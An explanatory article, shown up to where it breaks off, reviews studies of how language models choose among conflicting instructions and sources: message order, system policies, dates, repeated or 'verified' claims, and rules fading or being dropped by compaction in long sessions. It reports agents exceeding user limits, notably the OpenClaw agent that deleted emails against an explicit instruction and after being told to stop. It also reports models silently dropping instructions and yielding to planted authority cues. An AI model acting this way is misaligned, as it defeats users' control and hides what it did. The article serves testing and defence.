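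The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ranging from 0.6 to 122 billion parameters. They ran the Qwen models with reasoning mode both off and on, while the two gpt-oss models always reason. The resulting 26 configurations produced 1,887,356 scored replies. The researchers scored these with ordinary code, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgement.

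The table shows the range across configurations in each family. Percentages are shares of decided replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions.

| Which instruction won | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two in the same message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of two in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Later of two from the user, a tool or memory | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
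| Operator's policy, placed first, against a later instruction | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63% and 76% |

The first two rows come from a test that used the same two instructions, one from the user and one from memory. When both were in the same message as the task, the first instruction won 72 to 95% of the time across all configurations. When each had its own message, the first won 23 to 63% of the time. Splitting the text into separate messages therefore reversed the usual winner in many configurations, even though the instructions and their order stayed the same.

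In the system message, models also favored the first line. When the operator's policy and the repository's configuration conflicted there, the second line won only 11 to 36% of the time. On gpt-oss it won 29% and 33%. This fits poorly with OpenAI's rule that a later instruction supersedes an earlier one at the same level, although the two lines had different labels and a model might reasonably rank one above the other.

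The reversal more likely comes from different habits the models learned for the two layouts than from the design of the network. Splitting a message in two adds only a few marker tokens, which barely changes the distances between the instructions, and the causal mask stays the same. In training, however, a new message may often have changed or corrected an earlier one, while the lines within a message usually belonged together. WhoWins did not test this explanation directly.

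The position of the task also mattered. On Qwen3-14B without reasoning, the later instruction won 96% of the time when it came after the task, but 75% when both instructions came before the task. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an instruction after the task as a correction.

"The latest text wins" is a fair description of Qwen 3 when the conflicting texts are in separate messages. It is wrong for every tested model when the texts are in the same message. It is also wrong for gpt-oss when the earlier text is a developer's policy, at least in the replies where the model acts.

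### Whether the system message protects a policy

Under the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed, the operator's policy should override all the later sources. But when the policy came first, Qwen 3 followed it in only 6 to 17% of decided replies, less often than it followed an early instruction from the user, a tool or memory.

The better result on gpt-oss fits its training, since OpenAI trained those models to rank system, developer and user messages in that order. But the two families also differ in message format and in the software that ran them, so training may not explain the whole difference.

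The gap narrows if replies that followed neither instruction count as losses for the policy. Gpt-oss often asked a question instead of acting, so the rate at which it followed the policy falls from 63% to 35% for the 20-billion-parameter model and from 76% to 51% for the larger one. The largest Qwen 3.5 model scores about 30% by the same count. This count penalizes gpt-oss for asking, which can be the right response to a conflict, but it matters to a developer who needs the agent to carry out the policy.

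Laddha and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the message role from that of the label. They put the same labelled policy text first in the real system message in one run and first in a user message in another. For tasks that involved calling a tool or saving a file, the policy won less often in the system message than in the user message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

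The experiment changed both the policy's role and its position relative to the tool definitions, so it can't show whether the system role itself caused the drop. The harness uses these definitions to tell the model which tools it can use, and all three model families put them in the system or developer part of the text. A policy in the system message therefore sits beside the definitions, whereas the labelled copy comes after them.

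No configuration clearly showed the drop on formatting tasks, which need no tools of their own. This is consistent with the tool definitions causing the drop. But the developer role helped gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points on the tasks about ordering steps and declining actions, which do use tools. Tool definitions therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for the gpt-oss family.

The message role had a clearer effect when the policy came last. On gpt-oss, a policy in a developer message then won 88% of the time, while the same labelled text in a user message won 54 to 63% of the time. Moving the system message to the end also raised the policy's win rate on Qwen 3 by 20 to 48 points, but the policy still won a majority in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5 doesn't accept a system message at the end.

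A policy alone at the top of a message may be easier to follow than one inside a realistic prompt. Laddha and colleagues placed the instructions from 50 scenarios inside longer texts, including an operator prompt of about 200 words, a repository file and a page of notes. The policy's success rate fell from 76% to 46% on the smaller gpt-oss model and from 85% to 70% on the larger one. The results for Qwen went in both directions. The longer texts added both length and surrounding detail, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a test with isolated one-line instructions could make a gpt-oss deployment look safer than it is.

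### What reasoning and stated priorities change

Reasoning did not remove the effect of order in these conflicts. One Qwen 3.5 model with reasoning on followed the first of two lines in the same message 95% of the time, the highest figure in the study. Reasoning raised the policy's success rate at four of five Qwen 3 sizes but lowered it at five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes, though only two of those decreases held up when Laddha and colleagues checked each half of the scenarios separately. Looking harder for information helps a model when only one document has the answer, but it doesn't help the model decide which instruction should prevail.

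Reasoning helped more when the context included a ranking. In another test, each instruction had a priority number, and a rule in the system message gave precedence to the lower number. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, the largest Qwen 3.5 model obeyed this rule 76% of the time without reasoning and 95% with it. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning had the highest rate of any configuration, 98.5%, but counting replies that followed neither instruction as failures lowers this to 87%. On that count, the data ruled out 95% compliance for every configuration. An explicit precedence rule therefore helps, but it isn't enough when a mistake would be serious.

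### Conflicts among more than two sources

Results for pairs of sources do not determine which source wins when three conflict. Suppose a model chooses A over B half the time, and chooses either of them over C 70% of the time. Laddha and colleagues show that A could then win a three-way conflict 50% of the time or only 20%, depending on how the preferences combine. A team that tests the contract against the email, and each of them against a policy, doesn't know which the assistant will follow when all three conflict.

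WhoWins used results from pairs of conflicting sources to predict the outcome of conflicts among more sources. These predictions improved in every configuration when they accounted for the task's position. Adding a separate strength for each source helped on both gpt-oss models and most Qwen 3.5 configurations, but on only three of ten Qwen 3 configurations. Having several sources on the same side raised their share by at most seven points above what the pairs predicted. Even a reference based on the observed frequencies for each set and order of sources identified the winner in only 44 to 70% of replies, so much of the outcome still depends on the particular scenario and chance.

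Increasing the number of instructions from 2 to 12 had no consistent effect. This doesn't settle whether dilution happens in practice, because twelve short lines are tiny compared with the 10,000 tokens in the attention example.

### Conflicts that go unmentioned

The models' replies almost never disclosed that an instruction had been dropped. In every configuration, at most 2.92% of decided replies to a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict or hedged. Pandey's agents, which faced conflicts between memory and a skill file, also rarely mentioned them.

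The WhoWins figure excludes replies in which a model asked a question instead of choosing, so it understates how often gpt-oss raised the problem. Laddha and colleagues also searched for particular wording, which could have missed unusual phrasing, and they searched only the models' answers, not their reasoning. But a user who sees only the answer gets no warning if the model notices a conflict in its reasoning and doesn't mention it in the answer. If the clerk's assistant did this, she would read "30 days" with no sign that the contract gave another figure.

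### How far the results apply

WhoWins covers only open-weight models from three families, and its findings about gpt-oss come from just two of its 14 models. Commercial services add their own instructions and process the input in ways that outsiders can't see, so a hosted assistant may behave differently from all the models tested. Most of the instructions in WhoWins are single lines of English that AI agents wrote and the researchers reviewed. Each source has only one label wording, and each trial involves one task with at most six rounds of tool use, far shorter than a day's work by an agent.

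The scenarios also test which command a model obeys, whereas the clerk's question requires it to weigh evidence. Order may have a similar effect on how a model weighs evidence, but WhoWins can't show that it does. The direct check for a particular assistant is to give it the same contract and email in both orders, in a single message and in separate ones, and see whether the answer changes.

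## How dates, repetition and claims of authority affect which source wins

Even if the harness always lists the contract first and the email second, the answer may change if the email has a later date, if six colleagues quote it, or if someone adds the word "verified" to it. Researchers have tested these cues separately from the order of the texts, usually by keeping that order fixed or by averaging the results from both orders.

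### Publication dates

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a date alone can raise a text's ranking. Seven models ranked 100 search results by relevance for each of 129 queries, once without dates and once with an invented publication date at the start of each passage. The researchers dated the lowest-ranked passage January 1, 2025, and made each higher one a year older, so the top passage appeared to come from 1926.

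With the dates added, the top ten passages were 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places in the ranking.

This is weaker evidence of a preference for new text than it looks. The top ten started with the oldest dates, so any change in its membership, even a random one, made it newer. Random shuffling would also have made the bottom of the list older, as happened. Fang and colleagues don't describe a second run without dates, which would have shown how much the rankings vary anyway. The shift is also modest. Ranking strictly by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer, and just replacing the tenth passage with the 58th would produce a shift of 4.8 years.

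In the researchers' other, better-controlled experiment, four of the models chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated as equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again with the passages in the same order. Llama-3-8B reversed its choice in 25% of pairs, Llama-3-70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. Adding any text to such a close pair may have caused some of these reversals. The researchers reported no run with the same date on both passages, which would have helped check this.

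All seven models are old by current standards. A newer experiment suggests that a date's effect depends on how the date relates to the question.

### Dates that say nothing about the content

A document can have a date unrelated to when its content was true. If an agent downloads a contract from January today, the tool may record today as the collection date, even though the terms haven't changed since January.

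*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested such dates with two versions of each Wikipedia page. For example, a version from August 2024 lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a version from July 8, 2025, lists him with the Boston Bruins. Models had to name his team on July 16, 2025. They received both versions with their correct revision dates, so they had enough information to answer "Boston Bruins".

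Each version also had a collection date. In one run, this was July 16 for the older version and July 17 for the newer one. In the other, the researchers swapped the dates and changed nothing else. They tested the versions in both orders and averaged the scores.

The table shows how five open-weight models did depending on whether the older or the newer version had the collection date closer to the day in the question.

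| Collection dates that the researchers swapped | Effect on correct answers |
|---|---|
| The day in the question and the day after | Drop of 38 to 51 points |
| The day in the question and the day before | Drop of 29 to 40 points |
| One day and seven days after the day in the question | Drop of 28 to 39 points in four models, almost none in Qwen2.5-7B |
| Two dates a week apart, months after the day in the question | Change of less than 3 points |

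In the first-row comparison, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. For most of the questions it no longer got right, it gave the outdated fact from the older version.

The models tended to follow the version whose collection date matched the day in the question, whether the other version's date was a day earlier or a day later. They weren't simply choosing the newest date, because the matching version gained even when its date was the earlier of the two. In a follow-up on 128 pages, losses of 38 to 51 points remained even when the models were told not to select by collection date.

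Reasoning helped some models, reducing the loss for Qwen3.5-35B from 30 points to 11, but Nemotron-3-Nano lost 52 points even with reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. On a set of invented records, Claude Fable 5.1 lost 14 points at its low-effort setting, but almost all its answers still included the current fact. They were often just longer than the expected answer.

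So this problem seems largely solved in the strongest models tested, at least for short pairs of pages with clear revision dates. It could still affect a company that runs a smaller open model. Suppose the clerk's agent downloads the January contract today and reads the amendment from a copy it saved yesterday. If she asks what term applies today, the contract's later download date could lead the model to answer 45 days, even though the amendment is the newer document.

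Search can also introduce a preference for recent material. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about statutes. Systems with web search did much better on recent questions than on older ones that required an earlier version of the law. The study reports mixed evidence of a recency bias in the models themselves. An auditor who asks about a March invoice could therefore get the wrong term because the search returned only current documents.

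### Dates compared with reliability labels

A date can also be good evidence. If two nurses describe the same patient, the later report is usually a better guide to the patient's present condition.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use dates in this way. They invented a risk score that changed over time and gave models two sources about it, a series of measurements and a written summary. The model had to predict whether the next value would be high or low, and the sources pointed to opposite answers. In one test, both sources had timestamps, and the more recent one was always right. In another, both covered the same period, but the wrong one was visibly unreliable, either because half its numbers were missing or because it came with a note that its observations were incomplete or corrupted.

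The seven models followed the timestamps more consistently than the signs of unreliability. This suggests that a later date on the email could influence the clerk's assistant more than a note that the salesperson cannot change the contract. The evidence is weak because the models had at most 14 billion parameters and a corrupted record is different from a sender without authority.

Carletti and colleagues also added an external tool's forecast that contradicted the observations. When the observations came first, several Qwen3 models and Gemma-2 followed the forecast nearly every time, although they could predict the value almost perfectly from the observations alone. Llama-3 and Mistral followed it much less often.

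This was less clearly a mistake in judgement, because the prompt said that the forecasting tool had analysed the same observations, and a real tool might well be more accurate than a small language model. The models could not have known that the researchers had made every forecast wrong. Still, the result warns developers that a model may drop a correct conclusion drawn from the source data when a tool's output contradicts it.

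### Who said it and how many times

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) contains the most direct test of repetition. The test used invented people, buildings, products and other entities so that the models couldn't answer from what they had learned in training. Each of the 7,440 conflicts consisted of two tables about the same entity that differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social-media user. Thirteen open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then chose between the two versions.

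The researchers measured how much the attribution changed the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 70% when a government agency supports A and a social-media user supports B, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the result without sources removes any preference the model already had for A. Running every pair of conflicting tables in both orders kept their position from deciding the result.

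When claims weren't repeated, the models typically ranked government first, newspapers second, and people and social-media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social-media accounts with more followers.

Repetition could reverse this ranking. The researchers paired a government agency's answer with a conflicting one from social-media users and varied how the social-media answer appeared. The table shows how much each variation changed the average preference from its value without added support.

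| Support for the social-media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, each from a different user | 34 points |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30 points |
| One table with both users' names above it | 6 points |

All 13 models preferred the social-media answer when it appeared in two copies, but kept to the government agency's answer when a single table named both users. The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of people behind the claim.

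Email produces this kind of repetition automatically. If six people reply to the salesperson and each reply quotes the original message, "30 days" appears seven times in the thread, although only one person made the claim. The contract gives its figure once. A search tool can create the same imbalance by returning several overlapping passages from one document.

Repetition may matter less for commands than for facts, since extra sources on the same side made little difference in the WhoWins experiments. But those sources had different labels, whereas Schuster and colleagues repeated whole tables word for word.

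Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Further training worked better. Gemma-3-4B was trained on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table, and it was rewarded for giving the same probabilities for both. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33 points to 7 when government and social media sources conflicted. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of source. It is less certain to carry over to long email threads, where each copy has different text around it.

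The main results are similarly limited because the models chose between two answers without reasoning first, and none of them is a current frontier model. A model that compared the sources before answering might notice that two tables were identical, but Schuster and colleagues didn't test this.

### Claims that a source is verified

A text can also claim authority for itself. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and kept the questions the models answered correctly. They then repeated each question with a note saying, without evidence, that "the verified source" gave a different answer.

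In seven of the eight models, it changed 45 to 88% of the correct answers to the wrong one. The researchers also tested a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The table's last column compares how much each cue raised the rate of wrong answers.

| Model | Correct answers changed by the "verified source" note | Effect of the user's claim compared with the note's |
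|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | Almost none |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 82.9% | About three quarters as large |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | Similar |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | About a quarter as large |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | About a fifth as large |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.9% | Nearly as large |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | No increase from either |

AI companies have worked to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever a user says. GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 barely responded to the user's claim but often followed the note, so a model that resists users' claims may still follow a supposed source.

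In all five open-weight models, a note worded as a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and one that referred to a verified source changed the most. Kumar and Chopra tested four of these models with the claim of verification inside a retrieved document instead of a separate note. The models then gave the wrong answer in 41 to 70% of cases, compared with 83 to 98% for the note.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-zero rate is hard to interpret. The scoring program could read only about 77% of Gemini's answers, compared with more than 90% for each of the other models. Also, a model that ignored every note, including correct ones, would score near zero.

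In these experiments, the note conflicted with what the model had learned in training, not with a document in its context. So adding "verified by our legal team" to the salesperson's email could have a smaller effect when the signed contract is also in the context. It would still be sensible to test this before relying on an assistant to read contracts.

### Separating sources from users inside the model

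Kumar and Chopra also examined whether the same internal process makes a model agree with a source and with a user. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts with a wrong "verified source" note and subtracted the average for prompts without one. The difference is a direction in activation space, which they called the source direction. They calculated a user direction in the same way from the prompts with the supposed expert.

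They then removed each direction while the model was answering. If h is the list of activations and v is a direction of length one, the calculation is:

new h = h − (h · v) v

The term h · v measures how far h extends along v. For example, if h is (3, 5) and v is (1, 0), then h · v is 3 and the new h is (0, 5). The part of h that doesn't lie along v stays the same.

The table shows how removal changed the share of prompts on which the model agreed with the wrong answer, in percentage points.

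| Model | Direction removed | When a source gave the answer | When a user gave the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Removing the user direction left most of the agreement with sources in place in all three models, which suggests that a fix aimed at sycophancy may not stop a model from trusting a false source. But the two kinds of agreement are not fully separate, because in OLMo-3.1 removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

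The result is surprising because the two directions are nearly parallel. In GPT-OSS, their cosine similarity is 0.995, so only about a tenth of the user direction's length lies outside the source direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly record that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part records who did. This is their interpretation, since they did not isolate the shared part.

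A separate experiment supports the distinction between sources and users. The researchers changed the activations on the words that named the speaker, making those for a source more like those for a user, without changing the prompt. This closed 55 to 61% of the gap between agreement with sources and agreement with users in the three models. This result is more convincing than that of the removal experiment because the researchers fixed the settings beforehand and used new questions, whereas in the removal experiment they picked the layer with the strongest effect.

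OLMo-2 did not fit the pattern. Removing its source direction reduced agreement with the source by 66 points, but removing a control direction associated with the model's usual assistant persona reduced it by 70. It is therefore impossible to tell whether the source direction itself was responsible. In the other three models, removing the control direction changed agreement by less than 3 points.

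Gemma-4 followed the notes in most cases, but the researchers found no direction that reliably controlled this. They also calculated a broader authority direction from notes that endorsed both right and wrong answers. Removing it reduced agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 43% to 5% in Qwen3.5 and by 16 to 30 percentage points in three other models, but only from 59% to 56% in Gemma-4. In Gemma-4, the direction seems to indicate that a note is present without determining whether the model follows it.

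Removing the authority direction is not yet a practical fix. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the models could still use a correct note afterwards, which an assistant must do to pick up updates. They found no loss on general knowledge and maths questions, but the tests were small and could have missed a drop of 6 points or more.

### A user who insists

Suppose the assistant correctly answers 45 days, and the clerk replies, "No, it's 30," then repeats this twice more without giving a reason. Her last message is both the newest text and a repetition.

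The closest evidence comes from SYCON, a test in which a user keeps asserting something false over several turns. Kumar and Chopra ran it on five open-weight models. When the models' activations were left unchanged, models that at first rejected the false claim gave in later in 25 to 58% of dialogues according to one AI grader, and 31 to 56% according to another. The graders' results differed on which models gave in most often, so the comparison between models is unreliable.

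SYCON gives the model no document to rely on, so it can't show how often a user would persuade an assistant to contradict a contract clause. Being able to quote the clause might help the model hold its position, but many models give more weight to the user's latest message because it comes last and in a separate message.

If the clerk uploads the signed amendment, the assistant should change its answer for the invoices that the amendment covers. If she only repeats her claim, it should quote clause 14.2 and ask whether she has another document, because her authority to direct the assistant's work doesn't let her change the contract by insisting.

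### Vivid and irrelevant detail

The salesperson's email might include a story about a family business that nearly closed because a customer paid late. The story makes the email more memorable but is irrelevant to the payment term.

Some evidence suggests that irrelevant material can shift a model's judgement. Huang and colleagues gave three older models questions with and without details that should not affect the answer. In one type of question, for example, the model had to estimate how common a disease is after reading "Is it more or less than 80%?" Such details moved the models' judgements by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Warning the models about these reasoning errors made their answers slightly less accurate on this kind of question.

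The triggers were mostly numbers and framings, not vivid stories, so it is uncertain how much vividness matters, if at all. Irrelevant text may do more harm when it resembles the task, as in the experiments where models solved a neighbouring maths problem by mistake. A second contract with a different payment term could therefore be riskier than a dramatic story. A team can test the effect of vividness by comparing the assistant's answers with and without the story in an otherwise identical email.

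### When a cue is good evidence

Dates, reputations and agreement between sources are all useful evidence. A model that ignored them would often be wrong about facts on which no document is the final authority.

Suppose a government agency says a building opened in 1962 and a social-media user says 1964. Assume that one of them must be right, that both years are equally likely at first, and that such agencies are right 90% of the time and such users 60%. With n independent users supporting 1964, the odds in favour of 1962 are:

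(0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (0.6 / 0.4)ⁿ = 9 ÷ 1.5ⁿ

With one user, the odds are 6 to 1 in the agency's favor. With two, they are 4 to 1, so the agency is still 80% likely to be right. It would take six independent users to make 1964 the more likely year. But if one user posts the same claim six times, n is still 1, and the odds stay at 6 to 1. It can therefore be reasonable to side with a majority of independent witnesses, but not with a claim just because it has been copied more often.

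Reputation also depends on the subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. They consider trust in institutions generally good but reject a single ranking for every context, partly because outside interests can capture an institution.

A claim that a source is verified is useful only if unreliable sources are less likely to carry it than reliable ones. The word "verified" meets that condition if the harness adds it after checking a signature log, but not if it appears in the body of an email.

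An evaluation should therefore include cases where the cue is right. Kumar and Chopra recommend varying a claim's attribution and its truth separately. For the clerk's assistant, that means testing both a "verified" note that points to the signed amendment and one that points to the salesperson's email.

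## How standing rules lose force in long sessions

A standing rule is an instruction meant to hold for a whole session, such as "never email outside the company". Suppose a clerk tells her agent in the morning that it must not pay any invoice until she approves it, then spends hours asking it to match invoices with contracts. At four o'clock, the agent pays an invoice without asking her.

Her rule may still have been in the context but had less effect than in the morning, or the compaction summary may have left it out. The payment looks the same either way, so a reviewer has to check whether the rule was in the context that the harness sent just before the payment.

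### Rules that are still in the context

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested how well 12 models followed rules as a session grew longer. In each of 4,416 trials, an agent investigated a simulated fault in a web application. At turn 2, the user told it to read a policy file and acknowledge the eight rules inside. The user then made a few specific requests, and from then on only asked the agent to continue. At a chosen turn between 5 and 25, the user requested a detailed report, and a program checked the report against the rules.

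Three of the eight rules required an opening "STATUS:", a closing audit tag and the incident number. The other five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while every report included the incident number. A reviewer who checked only for the number would have missed the decline. The table shows the percentage of reports without bullet points for the four models for which Gamage recorded compliance with each rule separately.

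| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist, but the results only partly support this. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53% by turn 25, but it followed the bans on "however" and the first person in at least 90% of reports at every depth. Qwen omitted the required audit tag more than half the time at every depth. A model writing a long technical report is far more inclined to use bullet points and code blocks than the word "however", so the strength of the habit a rule must suppress may matter more than whether the rule is a prohibition.

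The model's own replies may also contribute. Each reply that includes the incident number or uses bullet points gives the model another example to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying from the effect of the growing distance between the rule and the current turn.

Gamage favors the explanation that the extra text dilutes the attention the rule receives, but didn't measure attention in any model and calls this a hypothesis.

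The agent received the rules in a tool result when it read the file, although the abstract describes them as system-prompt instructions. The system message only described the debugging job. The user's request to acknowledge the rules gave them some authority, but the study doesn't show how quickly a rule in the system message would lose force.

It also doesn't show what happens to rules with serious consequences. Gamage argues that a ban on revealing passwords has the same structure as a ban on bullet points, but didn't test such a ban. For the other eight models, the only figures are for the share of reports that broke at least one rule of any kind. That share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 in Llama 3.3 70B, showed no steady trend in GPT-4.1, and was 100% at every turn measured in GPT-4o-mini.

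Gemma's results show that a long session doesn't have to weaken a rule, but nobody has established why Gemma was unaffected.

### Finding the turn where compliance falls below half

Gamage summarises the decline as the turn at which compliance crosses 50%, and estimates it by drawing a straight line between two tested turns:

threshold = t₁ + (c₁ − 0.5) / (c₁ − c₂) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ is the last tested turn with compliance above 50%, t₂ is the next tested turn, and c₁ and c₂ are the compliance rates at those turns. If compliance is 70% at turn 10 and 40% at turn 13, the threshold is 10 + (0.2 / 0.3) × 3, which is turn 12.

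For Mistral and the ban on bullet points, the formula gives 10.6 turns, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7. That range is too wide to set a precise limit on session length.

Gamage calls the threshold "Safe Turn Depth", which is misleading because half the reports break the rule at that point. A company would want compliance much closer to 100% for a rule about payments. With a cut-off of 95%, Mistral would have no safe depth among the turns tested, because it complied only 73% of the time at turn 5.

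The threshold also depends on what else is in the context. Qwen's threshold of 7.1 turns applies to sessions with only three tools. When Gamage added definitions for 20 more tools, about 10,000 tokens, only 10% of Qwen's reports avoided bullet points even at turn 5. A team that measures a threshold should load the tools its agent will have. It may also do better to count tokens instead of turns, since the amount of text predicted failures in this study and the number of turns added almost nothing to the prediction.

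Gamage recommends repeating the rules before the threshold, but none of the trials tested this.

### Whether drift keeps growing

Researchers often call an agent's gradual departure from its original instructions "drift." The evidence is mixed on whether drift keeps growing for as long as a session lasts.

*Technical Report* (2025) evaluated agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and found some goal drift in every one. The agents faced competing goals and pressure to abandon their original goal. Further tests suggested that as the context grew longer, the agents became more likely to continue patterns already in it.

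More recent agents are better at keeping to their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), they managed a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and mostly kept to their goal of maximising profit under pressure. But when given the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. Switching to a better model mid-session may therefore fail to correct earlier mistakes, because the old model's actions are still in the context. How well a model followed the instruction hierarchy was a poor predictor of whether it would resist drift.

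Accuracy can also fall over a session without any rule losing force. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four open-weight models on logic, scheduling and seating problems. Each turn added one to three constraints, such as "Bob is not on Tuesday", and the answer had to satisfy all the constraints so far. Software kept a list of the constraints and checked each answer against it. In the most successful method, the model also had up to two chances to correct an error.

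Even with this help, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at turn 1 to 40% at turn 10. In nearly all the remaining errors, the list was consistent but the answer violated it. Kawada concludes that the models forget their earlier commitments.

The decline could also come from the growing number of constraints. The problems added about 1.7 constraints per turn on average, or about 17 by turn 10. If a model satisfied each constraint 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would answer correctly 92% of the time at turn 1 (0.95^1.7) and 42% at turn 10 (0.95^17). This is close to the observed decline, even though the calculation assumes the model stays equally reliable on each constraint throughout. Real constraints interact, so the calculation is only a rough check, but it shows that falling accuracy alone doesn't establish forgetting.

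*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, both in artificial rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, a more realistic test with many turns. This happens when a model partly corrects itself. Suppose each turn adds 6 points of drift and the model removes 20% of the drift already present. Drift then stops growing at 30 points, where the 6 points added equal the 6 removed. If a reminder raises the correction to 40%, drift levels off at 15. (These numbers are invented, but reminders did shift the level at which drift settled in the study.)

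A model can still follow a rule unreliably after drift levels off. Nemotron's compliance with the ban on bullet points stopped declining after turn 10, but stayed between 43% and 63%.

### Rules that compaction deletes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent then trashed and archived hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer to shut it down, according to her posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. She wrote that the workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

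That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and may have missed one. Losing her original instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, which she did twice, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The agent later claimed to remember the rule, but Yue had just restated it in her question, so the agent's answer doesn't show whether the rule was in its context when it deleted the emails.

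In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a gpt-oss-120b agent and a simulated inbox. They told the agent to suggest deletions but not to carry them out until the user approved. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and a scripted user then said something like "continue", without approving any deletion.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterward. The compaction summary kept the rule in 25 sessions and omitted it in 75. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions with the rule (8%) and 28 of the 75 without it (37%). The researchers used 20 random seeds and five versions of the "continue" message, so the sample is effectively smaller than 100.

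Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different rules into long conversations and agent sessions, and found that the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Some cases were unusually hard because the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations on average to make chat histories long enough, which gave the summariser little reason to treat a rule from the first one as still important. But retention was also low in ordinary coding sessions, which needed no joining. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written in real requests for software changes.

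*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found similar losses with more capable models. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program. The user's first message set three rules, which prohibited copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these rules, and the tenth omitted about two.

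This loss can go unnoticed because an agent can often finish the task without the rules. In the same study, compacting earlier, and therefore more often, had no measurable effect on the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models could reread their code from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The clerk's rule about approval is an instruction about how to work, so it is the kind a summary is most likely to drop.

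### Testing whether the missing rule causes the violation

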